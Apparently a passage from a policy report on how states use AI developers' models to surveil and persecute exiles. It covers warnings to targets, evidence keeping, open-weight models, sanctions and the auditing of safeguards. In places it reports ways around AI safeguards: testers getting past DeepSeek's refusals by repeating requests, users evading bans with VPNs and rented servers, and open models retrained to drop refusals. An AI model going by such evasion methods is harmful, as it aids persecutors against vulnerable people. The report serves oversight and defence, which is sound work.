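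Before telling an authority, the company should ask whether that authority controls the suspected user or works closely with whoever does. If the target lives abroad, the host country's police may be a good choice. They can often protect an event or an address without the target's whole file. If no authority is safe, the company should tell none and rely on its other options.

Child protection is much simpler. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. American law requires companies to make such reports and specifies who receives them, but there is no equivalent body for persecution.

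Companies also face pressure to report too much. Anthropic told the police about a man who had written to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He later said he was joking, and the police did not arrest him. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic had not given the police the transcripts, so they could not judge the threat for themselves. The law professor Eric Goldman had some sympathy for the company, because it could face significant liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. A company under that pressure could report a user before considering who would receive the information.

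### Warning the people targeted

People who know a state is profiling them can take precautions, such as moving a meeting, being wary of a friendly stranger or warning their families. These precautions matter because states can use data on where exiles live and travel to help plan an assault, a kidnapping or a killing, as Deibert (2026) explains in *Deibert Written Testimony Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee 12 March 2026*. Deibert founded Citizen Lab, where Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen work.

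In its surveillance cases, Anthropic mentions bans, better detection and information-sharing, but no warnings to the people targeted. It may have warned some of them privately. Its public report served as a warning to a few, since it mentions the *Uyghur Post* and the march in Vancouver. But the company published the report on 10 September, after stopping these operations between January and July, which could be too late for someone whose event was in the spring.

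Technology companies have warned the targets of spyware for years:

| Company | What it has done | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Warned users in more than 150 countries since 2021 about "mercenary spyware" | Does not explain what triggered a warning, because that could help attackers |
| Google | Warned account holders about government-backed attacks since 2012 | Sends warnings in batches and with a delay, to hide how it detects attacks |
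| Meta | Warned about 50,000 people in 2021 whom surveillance companies had targeted | Covers people on Meta's own platforms |

Meta's warnings are the closest precedent for an AI developer, because Meta treated profiling as the first stage of an attack and sent the warnings without waiting for someone to break into a phone.

All three companies warned their own users, whom they could reach through the account under attack. The targets of an AI-written dossier often have no account with the developer. The only contact details the developer has for them may be those in the dossier, which could be wrong or out of date. A state watching someone may also read their email, so a warning could reveal what the target knows. For a person inside China or Iran, receiving a message from an American company about state surveillance could be dangerous.

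Pundyk and colleagues therefore propose warning communities in languages and formats they can understand. For example, a developer could tell several Uyghur organisations in Turkey that someone has been collecting the locations of cultural events. Such a warning names no one and reaches people the dossier left out. It is less useful to a private person with no connection to those organisations, such as the instructor at the college affiliated with Falun Gong. When a file contains a person's address or daily route, the developer should try to reach that person through a trusted group that knows how to contact them safely.

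The advice has to be different too. Apple can tell a target to update the phone or switch on a stricter security mode, but those steps can't remove years of public posts from a police file. A useful warning would explain what kind of information the user collected, roughly when, and what the user seemed to want it for, and offer contact with someone who can help.

Vague or false warnings can do harm. Earlier Citizen Lab interviews found that digital threats leave exiles afraid and isolated, and lead them to censor themselves and give up advocacy. Vaguely telling people that a government may be interested in them could have the same effect, which is what the government wants. False warnings would also teach people to ignore real ones. So the company should warn people only after a human investigation, although it need not know exactly which agency is responsible.

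### Keeping evidence

Pundyk and colleagues want developers to keep detailed records of abusive incidents, including the information that connects the account to a state, according to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of their commentary's summary. A company would naturally close an abusive account and eventually delete the data, but digital repression that turned into physical harm has already led to civil lawsuits and criminal investigations. Pundyk and colleagues accept that the law on what a company may keep varies between countries and is still disputed.

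These records could be unusually valuable as evidence of discriminatory motive, which the code of the Xinjiang police app could not prove. An officer who types instructions to a language model may state that motive outright. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent from one user's requests to edit status reports.

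To be useful in court, a record should include both the user's requests and the model's answers, with dates, account details and notes on who has handled it since. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. A reply can change how a prompt reads. If the model refused, for example, the prompt is evidence of what the user wanted, but not that the user got it.

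WhatsApp, which Meta owns, set a precedent in 2019 when it warned roughly 1,400 people that customers of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group had targeted them, and sued the company. A US jury awarded WhatsApp damages in 2025. WhatsApp had two advantages: it was a victim itself, because the attacks ran through its servers, and it was suing a company instead of a state. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) explains that exiles who try to hold a government responsible face rules on state immunity, limits on courts' power to hear cases about events abroad, and other governments' diplomatic interests. The evidence may therefore have to last for years before any court can use it.

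Keeping records of persecution cases for a long time conflicts with privacy, because the records contain the dossiers on victims. A thief or a hostile government that obtained the archive could use the dossiers to target the same people. The company can reduce this danger by keeping only confirmed cases, encrypting them, and storing the victims' details separately from the evidence about the user.

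### Publishing what happened

Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to treat transnational repression as its own category, separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations. They base their proposals on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The summary reports finding no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI as of 8 November.

A separate category for the targeting of exiles is useful for deciding how to respond, because exiles usually have a host government and community organisations that a company can contact, while people at home may have neither. It is less useful for describing the operations. The Chinese "stability maintenance" users monitored local petitioners as well as activists abroad, and splitting such a case in two would hide the fact that the same offices do both. A report could avoid this by giving such a case both labels.

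OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It will focus on violence prevention and other community safety issues, though Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular figures. Persecution would fit in the report only if OpenAI counts a police list of a minority's leaders as violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mainly concerns people who threaten attacks, such as mass shootings and bombings, rather than officials who plan arrests.

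## Whether safeguards matter when other models are available

A security bureau that loses its account with one company can download an open-weight model the same day. Anyone can copy such a model's parameters and run it without the developer's involvement. If the bureau runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't use classifiers to flag its requests, have investigators read them, or cut off its access.

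An open model's own refusals are a weak obstacle, because users can retrain it or just ask again. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattacks. DeepSeek occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

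If determined persecutors can always switch to another model, safeguards on closed models mainly burden everyone else. A human rights group has its conversations scanned and some of its requests refused, while the police persecuting people use a different model. Safeguards could even do harm if they drive the police from a service where investigators might notice them to running a model on their own machines, where no investigator can see what they do.

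Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that the company had seen users move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. The Chinese police teams in OpenAI's report said they were already using local models.

### A lag of months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

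The lag at release has gone up and down over the years. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For cyber skills, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work.

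### What repression needs

Police only need a model that is good enough. The users in Anthropic's surveillance cases worked without its most capable models, and the company had stopped them all by July 2026. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, is more capable than any model those users had, because no publicly available closed model matched its score before September.

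Much of the work needs far less than that. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine models on 34 political science tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, tone or the writer's position. Five of the models could run on one laptop with 32 GB of memory. Hilbig scored the models by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or labels the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.668, and the best laptop model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.648.

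Hilbig compared the best commercial model with the best laptop model on each task. Their scores were almost equal on simple tasks (0.740 against 0.735), but the commercial models scored higher on tasks with many labels or several outputs per text (0.605 against 0.555).

The laptop models were also fast enough for police work. Gemma 4 26B took about seven minutes to label 500 texts. At that speed, one laptop would need about a day and a half to label the 155,216 tweets that the Iranian organisation analysed. Accuracy might be worse in Persian, or in the minority languages that Ryan and colleagues found commercial Chinese models handled badly. An F1 score of about 0.65 also means many mistakes, though they may not deter the police.

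Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread most in repetitive automation. Routine monitoring, such as reading the same channels and writing the same briefing every morning, is that kind of work, so the objection that users can switch to another model is largely right in this case.

### What refusal still achieves

One reply is that refusal delays persecutors and raises their costs, but there is little evidence for this. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi was under way about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan it, so any delay was short. Switching to another model can also save money. AISI estimated that a long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

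But a bureau also needs hardware and staff to run the model, and this seems to slow adoption. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that most police applications of DeepSeek were still pilots in late 2025, and that officers mostly used it for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Chinese security bodies also kept using Claude in 2026, and evidently thought it was worth evading Anthropic's regional ban even though free domestic models were available. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much the bans hinder such users, because that would require following the same users from one model to the next.

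There is better evidence that safeguards expose operations. The Chinese police user's reports mentioned a rare Japanese hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. One X account that used the hashtag had attacked the dissident Li Ying and the group Safeguard Defenders ten months earlier, which connected two campaigns that might otherwise have looked separate. OpenAI could not have made that connection if the user had edited the reports with a local model.

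However, this exposure came from monitoring rather than refusal, and monitoring works only while some officials are careless enough to use a foreign company's servers.

The best models may also matter more for building surveillance systems than for running them. The Malian consultant had Claude do the engineering but installed a local model to write the dossiers. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report divided the work similarly, building targeting software with Claude and connecting it to a model on an internal network. Neither would have needed Claude if the local model had been equally good at engineering, although convenience may partly explain why they used it.

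Tests partly support this. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, whereas on short tasks it was only four months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

But the advantage doesn't last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Spyware makers need that skill. A developer that refuses to build spyware can therefore expect to delay it by months, which matters to the people the spyware would have exposed in that time.

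The last reply is about complicity, which no measurement can settle. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist named George is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, someone more zealous will take it. Someone who counts only consequences should tell George to accept, but Williams thought this ignores the difference between what George does and what others do. If a developer's model lists a minority's leaders for a police force, the developer is likewise responsible for the list, even if the force could have used DeepSeek.

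This seems right, and it is enough to justify refusing the work, but not every safeguard. Scanning millions of conversations or turning away human rights groups burdens other people, and a company can't justify that just by saying that it took no part in persecution itself. It needs some evidence that the measures protect someone.

### Sanctions and chip controls

Governments can also restrict what persecutors buy. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese police bodies and companies on its Entity List because of abuses in Xinjiang. American firms need a licence to sell most technology to listed organisations. The list included the camera maker Hikvision and Megvii, whose Face++ software was in the Xinjiang police app.

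It is unclear whether this protected anyone. No published study appears to have measured whether the listings reduced the number of people under surveillance. The authorities kept buying surveillance equipment, largely through the Chinese distributors that C4ADS identified, and sanctions on manufacturers can miss these distributors. A listed company may still pay more for parts or lose foreign customers.

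One of Anthropic's weapons cases shows in unusual detail how buyers get around trade controls. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong for European-made goods, including German magnetometers. The manager calculated how much the price would rise at each step and told a superior that the route passed through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Anthropic does not establish how many of the goods arrived. The case suggests that European controls made such goods more expensive and slower to obtain, but not unobtainable.

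Chip controls apply earlier in the supply chain. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The controls did not cause the whole gap, because American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway.

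Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, but a small model can run on a laptop. Chip controls may therefore delay the next Chinese model, but they do little to stop a police bureau from using an existing one. According to a Jamestown Foundation article, Chinese army researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on less advanced domestic processors, though the article also lists limited computing power and training chips among the hurdles China still faces.

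### Customer checks and licences

A developer that sells a model to a government agency can ask which unit will use it, on what data and under what law. It can write the answers into the contract, forbid resale, and stop support if the agency lies. The developer can't make these checks if the agency opens an ordinary account under a false name.

Anthropic's rules on where customers may be located did not keep determined users out. The procurement manager used a VPN, and a Russian team building armed drones connected through rented servers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the drone team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. Identity checks on those eight would probably have found real freelancers with real clients.

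Resale also weakens safeguards. The Pentagon gained access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and Chinese AI firms passed their own customers' requests on to Claude. Checking the first buyer does little unless that buyer has to check its own customers.

With open weights, the developer has only the licence, and some licences, such as DeepSeek's current one, set no limits on use. Even a strict licence is hard to enforce, for four reasons:

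- The developer often doesn't know who has a copy, because people can pass copies on.
- It can't see what anyone does with the model on a private machine.
- It can't switch the model off, so its main remedy is to sue.
- A police force can claim state immunity abroad, and its own country's courts may side with it.

A licence has more effect on companies that would suffer from breaking it. A cloud provider or a contractor that also works for European governments might turn down a job that would violate the licence. But developers compete for users, and a developer that adds restrictions may lose users to a rival that has none.

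Testing a model before release could help in principle, because nobody has a copy yet. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk do not yet cover open models. Persecution would be hard to test for in any case. A developer might remove knowledge of nerve agents from a model without much loss to ordinary users, but it can't remove the ability to translate posts, extract names and summarise files without ruining the model for everyone.

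### The case for open weights

The privacy of open models makes them useful to the police, but it also protects the people the police pursue. A group documenting arrests can use an open model to work through leaked files without sending victims' names to a company, and no company can close the group's account by mistake. The group can also keep the same version of the model for years. Hilbig values this for research, and it would help investigators who may have to explain their methods in court.

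Being able to run a model on a laptop matters most to people who trust neither their own government's companies nor foreign ones. An Iranian lawyer, for example, may reasonably fear a domestic chatbot and may be unable to open an account with an American company without a VPN and false details. A model on the lawyer's own laptop avoids both problems, though the police can still seize the laptop.

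Users can also remove refusals that serve the state, such as those Liu and colleagues found in Chinese models. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market, which means many activists will end up using them. Someone with the skills can retrain an open model to help with a petition, just as a police technician can retrain one to help with a watchlist.

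Open models probably help a large security service more than they help its critics. A state already has the registries, phone records and camera footage that a model can sort, and exiles have nothing comparable.

That is still a weak reason to stop releasing new open models. Nobody can recall the models that police have already downloaded, and those are good enough for most sorting, translating and report-writing. A better open model would add little to this work, though it could help a lot with building spyware and interception systems. The argument for withholding powerful open models therefore rests mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks, where the newest abilities matter more.

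## Auditing the safeguards

Most of the evidence that developers' safeguards work comes from the developers themselves. An audit would let someone else check, against criteria fixed in advance, whether a company does what it promises. Audits are most useful for models that run on the company's own servers. Once people have downloaded a model, an auditor can still test what it refuses, but has no detection system or accounts to inspect.

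### What an auditor would check

| What to check | Access needed | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The written rule | Published policies, internal guidance and every exception the company has granted | An exception lets a police force do what the public policy forbids |
| The model's refusals | Each version of the model that customers use, with its usual instructions | The model lists a minority's leaders for a ministry, or turns away a human rights group |
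| The detection system | Permission to plant test accounts, plus records of what the system flagged | Planted accounts go unnoticed, or the company bans an archive of arrests |
| The handling of cases | Case files without victims' details, and interviews with investigators | An account stays open for months after the first flag, or the company reports it to the persecutors |
| Contracts with governments | Full contracts, resellers' terms, bills and support records | A contract drops the ban, or engineers help a customer break it |

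OpenAI and Anthropic can both relax some rules for governments, but outsiders don't know how often they do so or for whom. An auditor could find out quickly from a list of every exception, with the reason for it and the name of whoever approved it.

Testing refusals takes more work because the auditor should use paired tests that also measure over-refusal. The auditor should also run these tests on any version of the model built for governments, which may refuse fewer requests than the ordinary version.

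Audits also have to be repeated. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reports the view of Marlena Wisniak, a digital rights specialist, that a single assessment of an AI agent soon goes out of date because the agent changes as it builds up memory and gains access to more tools. Wisniak would look first at policing and immigration enforcement, where the most autonomous systems tend to target people who can do little to resist.

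### What the test results would prove

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that fails on 1 percent of requests would pass this test about 4.9 percent of the time, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. At that rate, police who made 10,000 such requests a month would get about 100 useful answers. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the auditor would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

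The 300 requests must also be independent. If the auditor wrote ten requests and reworded each one 30 times, they could provide little more evidence than ten tests. Ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26 percent.

To test detection, the auditor can plant accounts that imitate misuse, using invented people and places so that nobody real is at risk. If the company finds 14 of 20 such accounts, the measured detection rate is 70 percent, but with so few accounts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. If it finds 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63 to 76 percent.

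Both calculations treat the tests as a random sample of real misuse, but nobody has a list of all real misuse to sample from. The auditor has to imitate cases that companies have already caught, which may differ from those they missed. Prompts in English provide little evidence about how safeguards handle prompts in Uyghur, and an account that runs for two weeks is a poor imitation of a bureau that works for a year. Planting more accounts, even 2,000, would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them if the accounts don't resemble real misuse.

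Splitting the tests by language or type of work shows where the gaps are, but leaves fewer tests in each group. If the auditor divides 300 requests equally among ten languages, 30 clean results in one language are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 percent there.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control. It interviewed 60 people in the country between May and September, and also spoke to Facebook employees. According to Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), which is Facebook's account of the results, BSR concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

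Facebook agreed. By November it had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, close to its target of 100, although it had announced its hiring plan before BSR finished. It also preserved data from accounts it had removed, and by August 2020 it had begun giving such data to UN investigators. However, it promised only to look into BSR's recommendation of a separate human rights policy.

Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls the report "anodyne" and argues that news coverage made it sound more like an admission of guilt than it was. The report also came late, a year after the army's attacks on the Rohingya.

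An auditor needs access to more than the content a company caught, as one of Facebook's figures shows. In the third quarter of 2018, the company acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar, and it had found 63 percent of them itself, up from 13 percent in late 2017. That percentage leaves out all the hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught. To estimate how much of the total Facebook detected, an auditor would have needed Burmese speakers to read a random sample of all posts.

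### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). Its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does on other companies' clouds.

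On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. By 25 September the investigation had found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, and Microsoft had switched off some of the services.

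Covington reviewed Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. An auditor can learn a good deal from such records, because a customer that stores a huge number of recordings is billed for the storage. But an auditor can't tell from business records what the recordings contain or how the unit used them.

IHRB, a human rights institute, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the May review had a clean result because the people who knew the most about the system told the reviewers the least. Microsoft's engineers in Israel included former members of Unit 8200, and staff there appeared to understand the system's military purpose. The journalists had sources in the unit itself. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*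 that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not reach without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

An auditor should talk to people outside the company, such as former employees and those under surveillance, and be wary of the phrase "no evidence". In May, that phrase covered both what reviewers had examined and found clean and what they had no means of examining.

The consequences were limited. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, and gave employees a way to report concerns anonymously. IHRB adds that the head of the Israeli subsidiary left and that Microsoft put the business under its French management.

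In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to release the investigation's findings. Microsoft's final summary is brief and in the company's own words. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that the summary does not mention the staff departures.

### Assessments that recur

The Facebook and Microsoft reviews followed a scandal. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, assesses its member companies every two to three years. It mainly examines how they respond when governments demand users' data or the removal of content.

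The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) gives companies a lot of control over their own assessments. A company chooses its assessor from an accredited pool, negotiates the price, and may write the first draft of most of the report. It can also have confidential material removed. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to follow the group's principles, with improvement over time.

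Other rules limit that control. Members from outside the companies propose cases for the assessor to study, and the report must explain why the assessor left any out. The assessor must also state whether the company provided enough information. Companies have withheld material before. In the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014), assessors reported that claims of attorney-client privilege had limited their access.

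The Global Network Initiative's 2021–22 assessments covered 11 companies, including Microsoft, with 114 interviews and 88 cases. Its board found that all 11 were acting in good faith, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). A company can act in good faith and still have weak safeguards, and because much of the evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot tell which of the 11 had weak safeguards. The process was also not designed to discover what a military customer kept in Microsoft's cloud.

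Six companies completed assessments in 2025, including Google and Meta, which GNI had also assessed in the earlier round. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes recommendations that mostly concern management. For example, Zoom was advised to set up a human rights function under a senior director, and the African telecoms company MTN was advised to simplify its handbook for local staff.

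The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company hires and pays its own auditor. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, publish the report with confidential parts removed, and explain what it will do about any failures. The law also restricts the other work an auditor may do for the company, bars fees that depend on the result, and limits how long the company can keep the same auditor. In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors found that the platforms met most of their obligations but failed to meet some.

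These powers are much stronger than those of GNI's assessors. But the auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties, such as assessing its own risks, and even a careful risk assessment can overlook a small minority. The two systems can also overlap. Anjum reports that Google built the EU requirements into its existing risk assessment process, and that the Wikimedia Foundation based both its GNI assessment and its first EU risk assessment on the same earlier human rights work. This saves effort, but both assessments may miss anything the earlier work missed.

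### New audit rules for AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of large AI developers. From 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million the year before must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small amounts for companies of that size. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls.

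California followed in September with two laws, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for organisations that verify AI systems. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the other creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

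*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. It defines four levels of assurance, from short audits to continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information and would examine both a company's products and how it makes safety decisions. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compares that level to the limited-access outside testing that developers already allow. An auditor at that level could probably test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but might never see a case file or a government contract.

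The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, is more cautious. It treats outside assessments as an addition to internal safety work, for use "where appropriate".

None of this guarantees that anyone will check for persecution. The Illinois law requires developers to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that 12 developers had published by December 2025. Most cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and several cover AI that automates AI research. None lists persecution or surveillance among its main threats. Nvidia's and Cohere's come closest, by mentioning unlawful discrimination.

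For example, OpenAI's Model Spec lists persecution among the harms its models should never facilitate, but the framework that METR examined tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An auditor who checked only that framework could pass the company without testing how the model responds to requests about minorities. Developers could close this gap by adding persecution to their frameworks, and California's working groups could include it in their standards.

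Even then, the tests might be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

### Classified use and deleted data

Outside auditors can see least in classified government work, where the danger may be greatest. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had nothing to show an auditor about how the department used Claude. IHRB notes that Claude was reportedly the most widely deployed frontier model on the American military's classified networks.

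Before an agency deploys a model, an auditor with no security clearance can still test the exact version the agency will receive and check whether training or the instructions supplied with the model have weakened any refusals. If the contract is secret, a lawyer with clearance could at least confirm whether it contains the ban on persecution.

Only someone with access to the agency's systems can check what happens afterwards. In the United States, this could be the department's inspector general or a congressional committee. Both have clearances and legal powers that private auditors lack, but they are part of the same state as the agency. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. State inspectors are therefore least reliable when a government has decided to persecute someone.

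A security clearance may also prevent an employee from telling head office what a customer is doing. Microsoft is now reviewing how it manages its staff's security clearances in some foreign markets. An auditor should ask which employees can't answer its questions, and the audit report should state what share of the company's government business no independent party has examined.

Deleted data causes a similar problem with ordinary customers. Some businesses pay for a service that does not store their conversations, often for good reasons such as protecting patients or legal clients, so the auditor has no past conversations to sample. The auditor can still plant test accounts with the same settings to see whether the detection system works before the data are deleted, and can look for odd patterns in bills and support requests, as Covington did. If the company runs no checks on these customers,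 the auditor should count them as unmonitored.

### Payment, leaks and publication

In all of these precedents, the audited company chose or hired the reviewers, and the Illinois law keeps this arrangement. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The risk of ruin did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's fraudulent books, though the Transparency Coalition cites the firm's later collapse to argue that auditors have their reputations at stake. Investors could also sue over Enron's accounts, whereas a family in Xinjiang has little chance of suing an auditor in California.

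It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the auditors. Where no regulator will do that, GNI's rule that outsiders propose cases is an inexpensive partial remedy, because it makes it harder to steer the auditor towards the company's best work.

The developer receives every prompt an auditor sends to a model on its servers, and might train on it, even by accident. Auditors should therefore write new tests for each round and also repeat some old ones. If a model refuses 99 percent of the old harmful requests but only 85 percent of equally difficult new ones, it was probably trained on the old ones. If the auditor also plants accounts to test the developer's detection team, nobody on that team should know which accounts they are. One senior person outside the team should know, so that the developer doesn't report a planted account to the police.

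Publishing audit results can cause harm. A quoted dossier could expose the person it describes, and a detailed explanation of why the company missed certain accounts would help perpetrators avoid detection. But companies can also use these dangers as an excuse to publish very little.

The auditor can mostly avoid both problems by publishing overall figures and keeping the details confidential. The public report would give the number of tests, the failure rate for each language and type of request, the number of exceptions for governments, and how long the company took to act on the cases it found. The auditor would share the prompts, the signals the detection system uses, and anything about victims only with the company and a regulator. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, it could delay publishing that finding until the company fixes the weakness or a deadline passes.

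### Who represents the targeted groups

People from targeted groups know things that auditors don't, such as which village name reveals someone's religion, or which question from a stranger would frighten them. Wisniak argues that companies developing the most advanced AI often overlook marginalised communities and people outside the West. BSR's 60 interviews in Myanmar are a better model for audits than interviewing only employees.

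Deciding who can speak for a group is harder. Exile organisations are the easiest to reach, but their leaders may have left decades ago and may disagree about politics or religion. Governments set up friendly associations that claim to represent minorities, and security services try to infiltrate the genuine ones. Some targeted people, such as army deserters or women who refuse to wear the hijab, may have no organisation.

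The auditor should choose the representatives, because a company would be tempted to pick its friendliest critics. The auditor should consult several organisations for each group, pay them for their time, and look for people whom the group's established leaders tend to ignore.

These representatives could help write the tests, judge whether an answer would put someone in danger, and publish their own objections if they think the auditor was too lenient. They do not need to see the victims' files, and sharing those files would create another place from which names could leak. They should also be able to take part anonymously, since Chinese police have questioned exiles' relatives within hours of a protest. People still living in Xinjiang or Iran can rarely take part safely, so the auditor will often have to rely on people who left recently. The auditor should state in the report which groups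 it could not consult.
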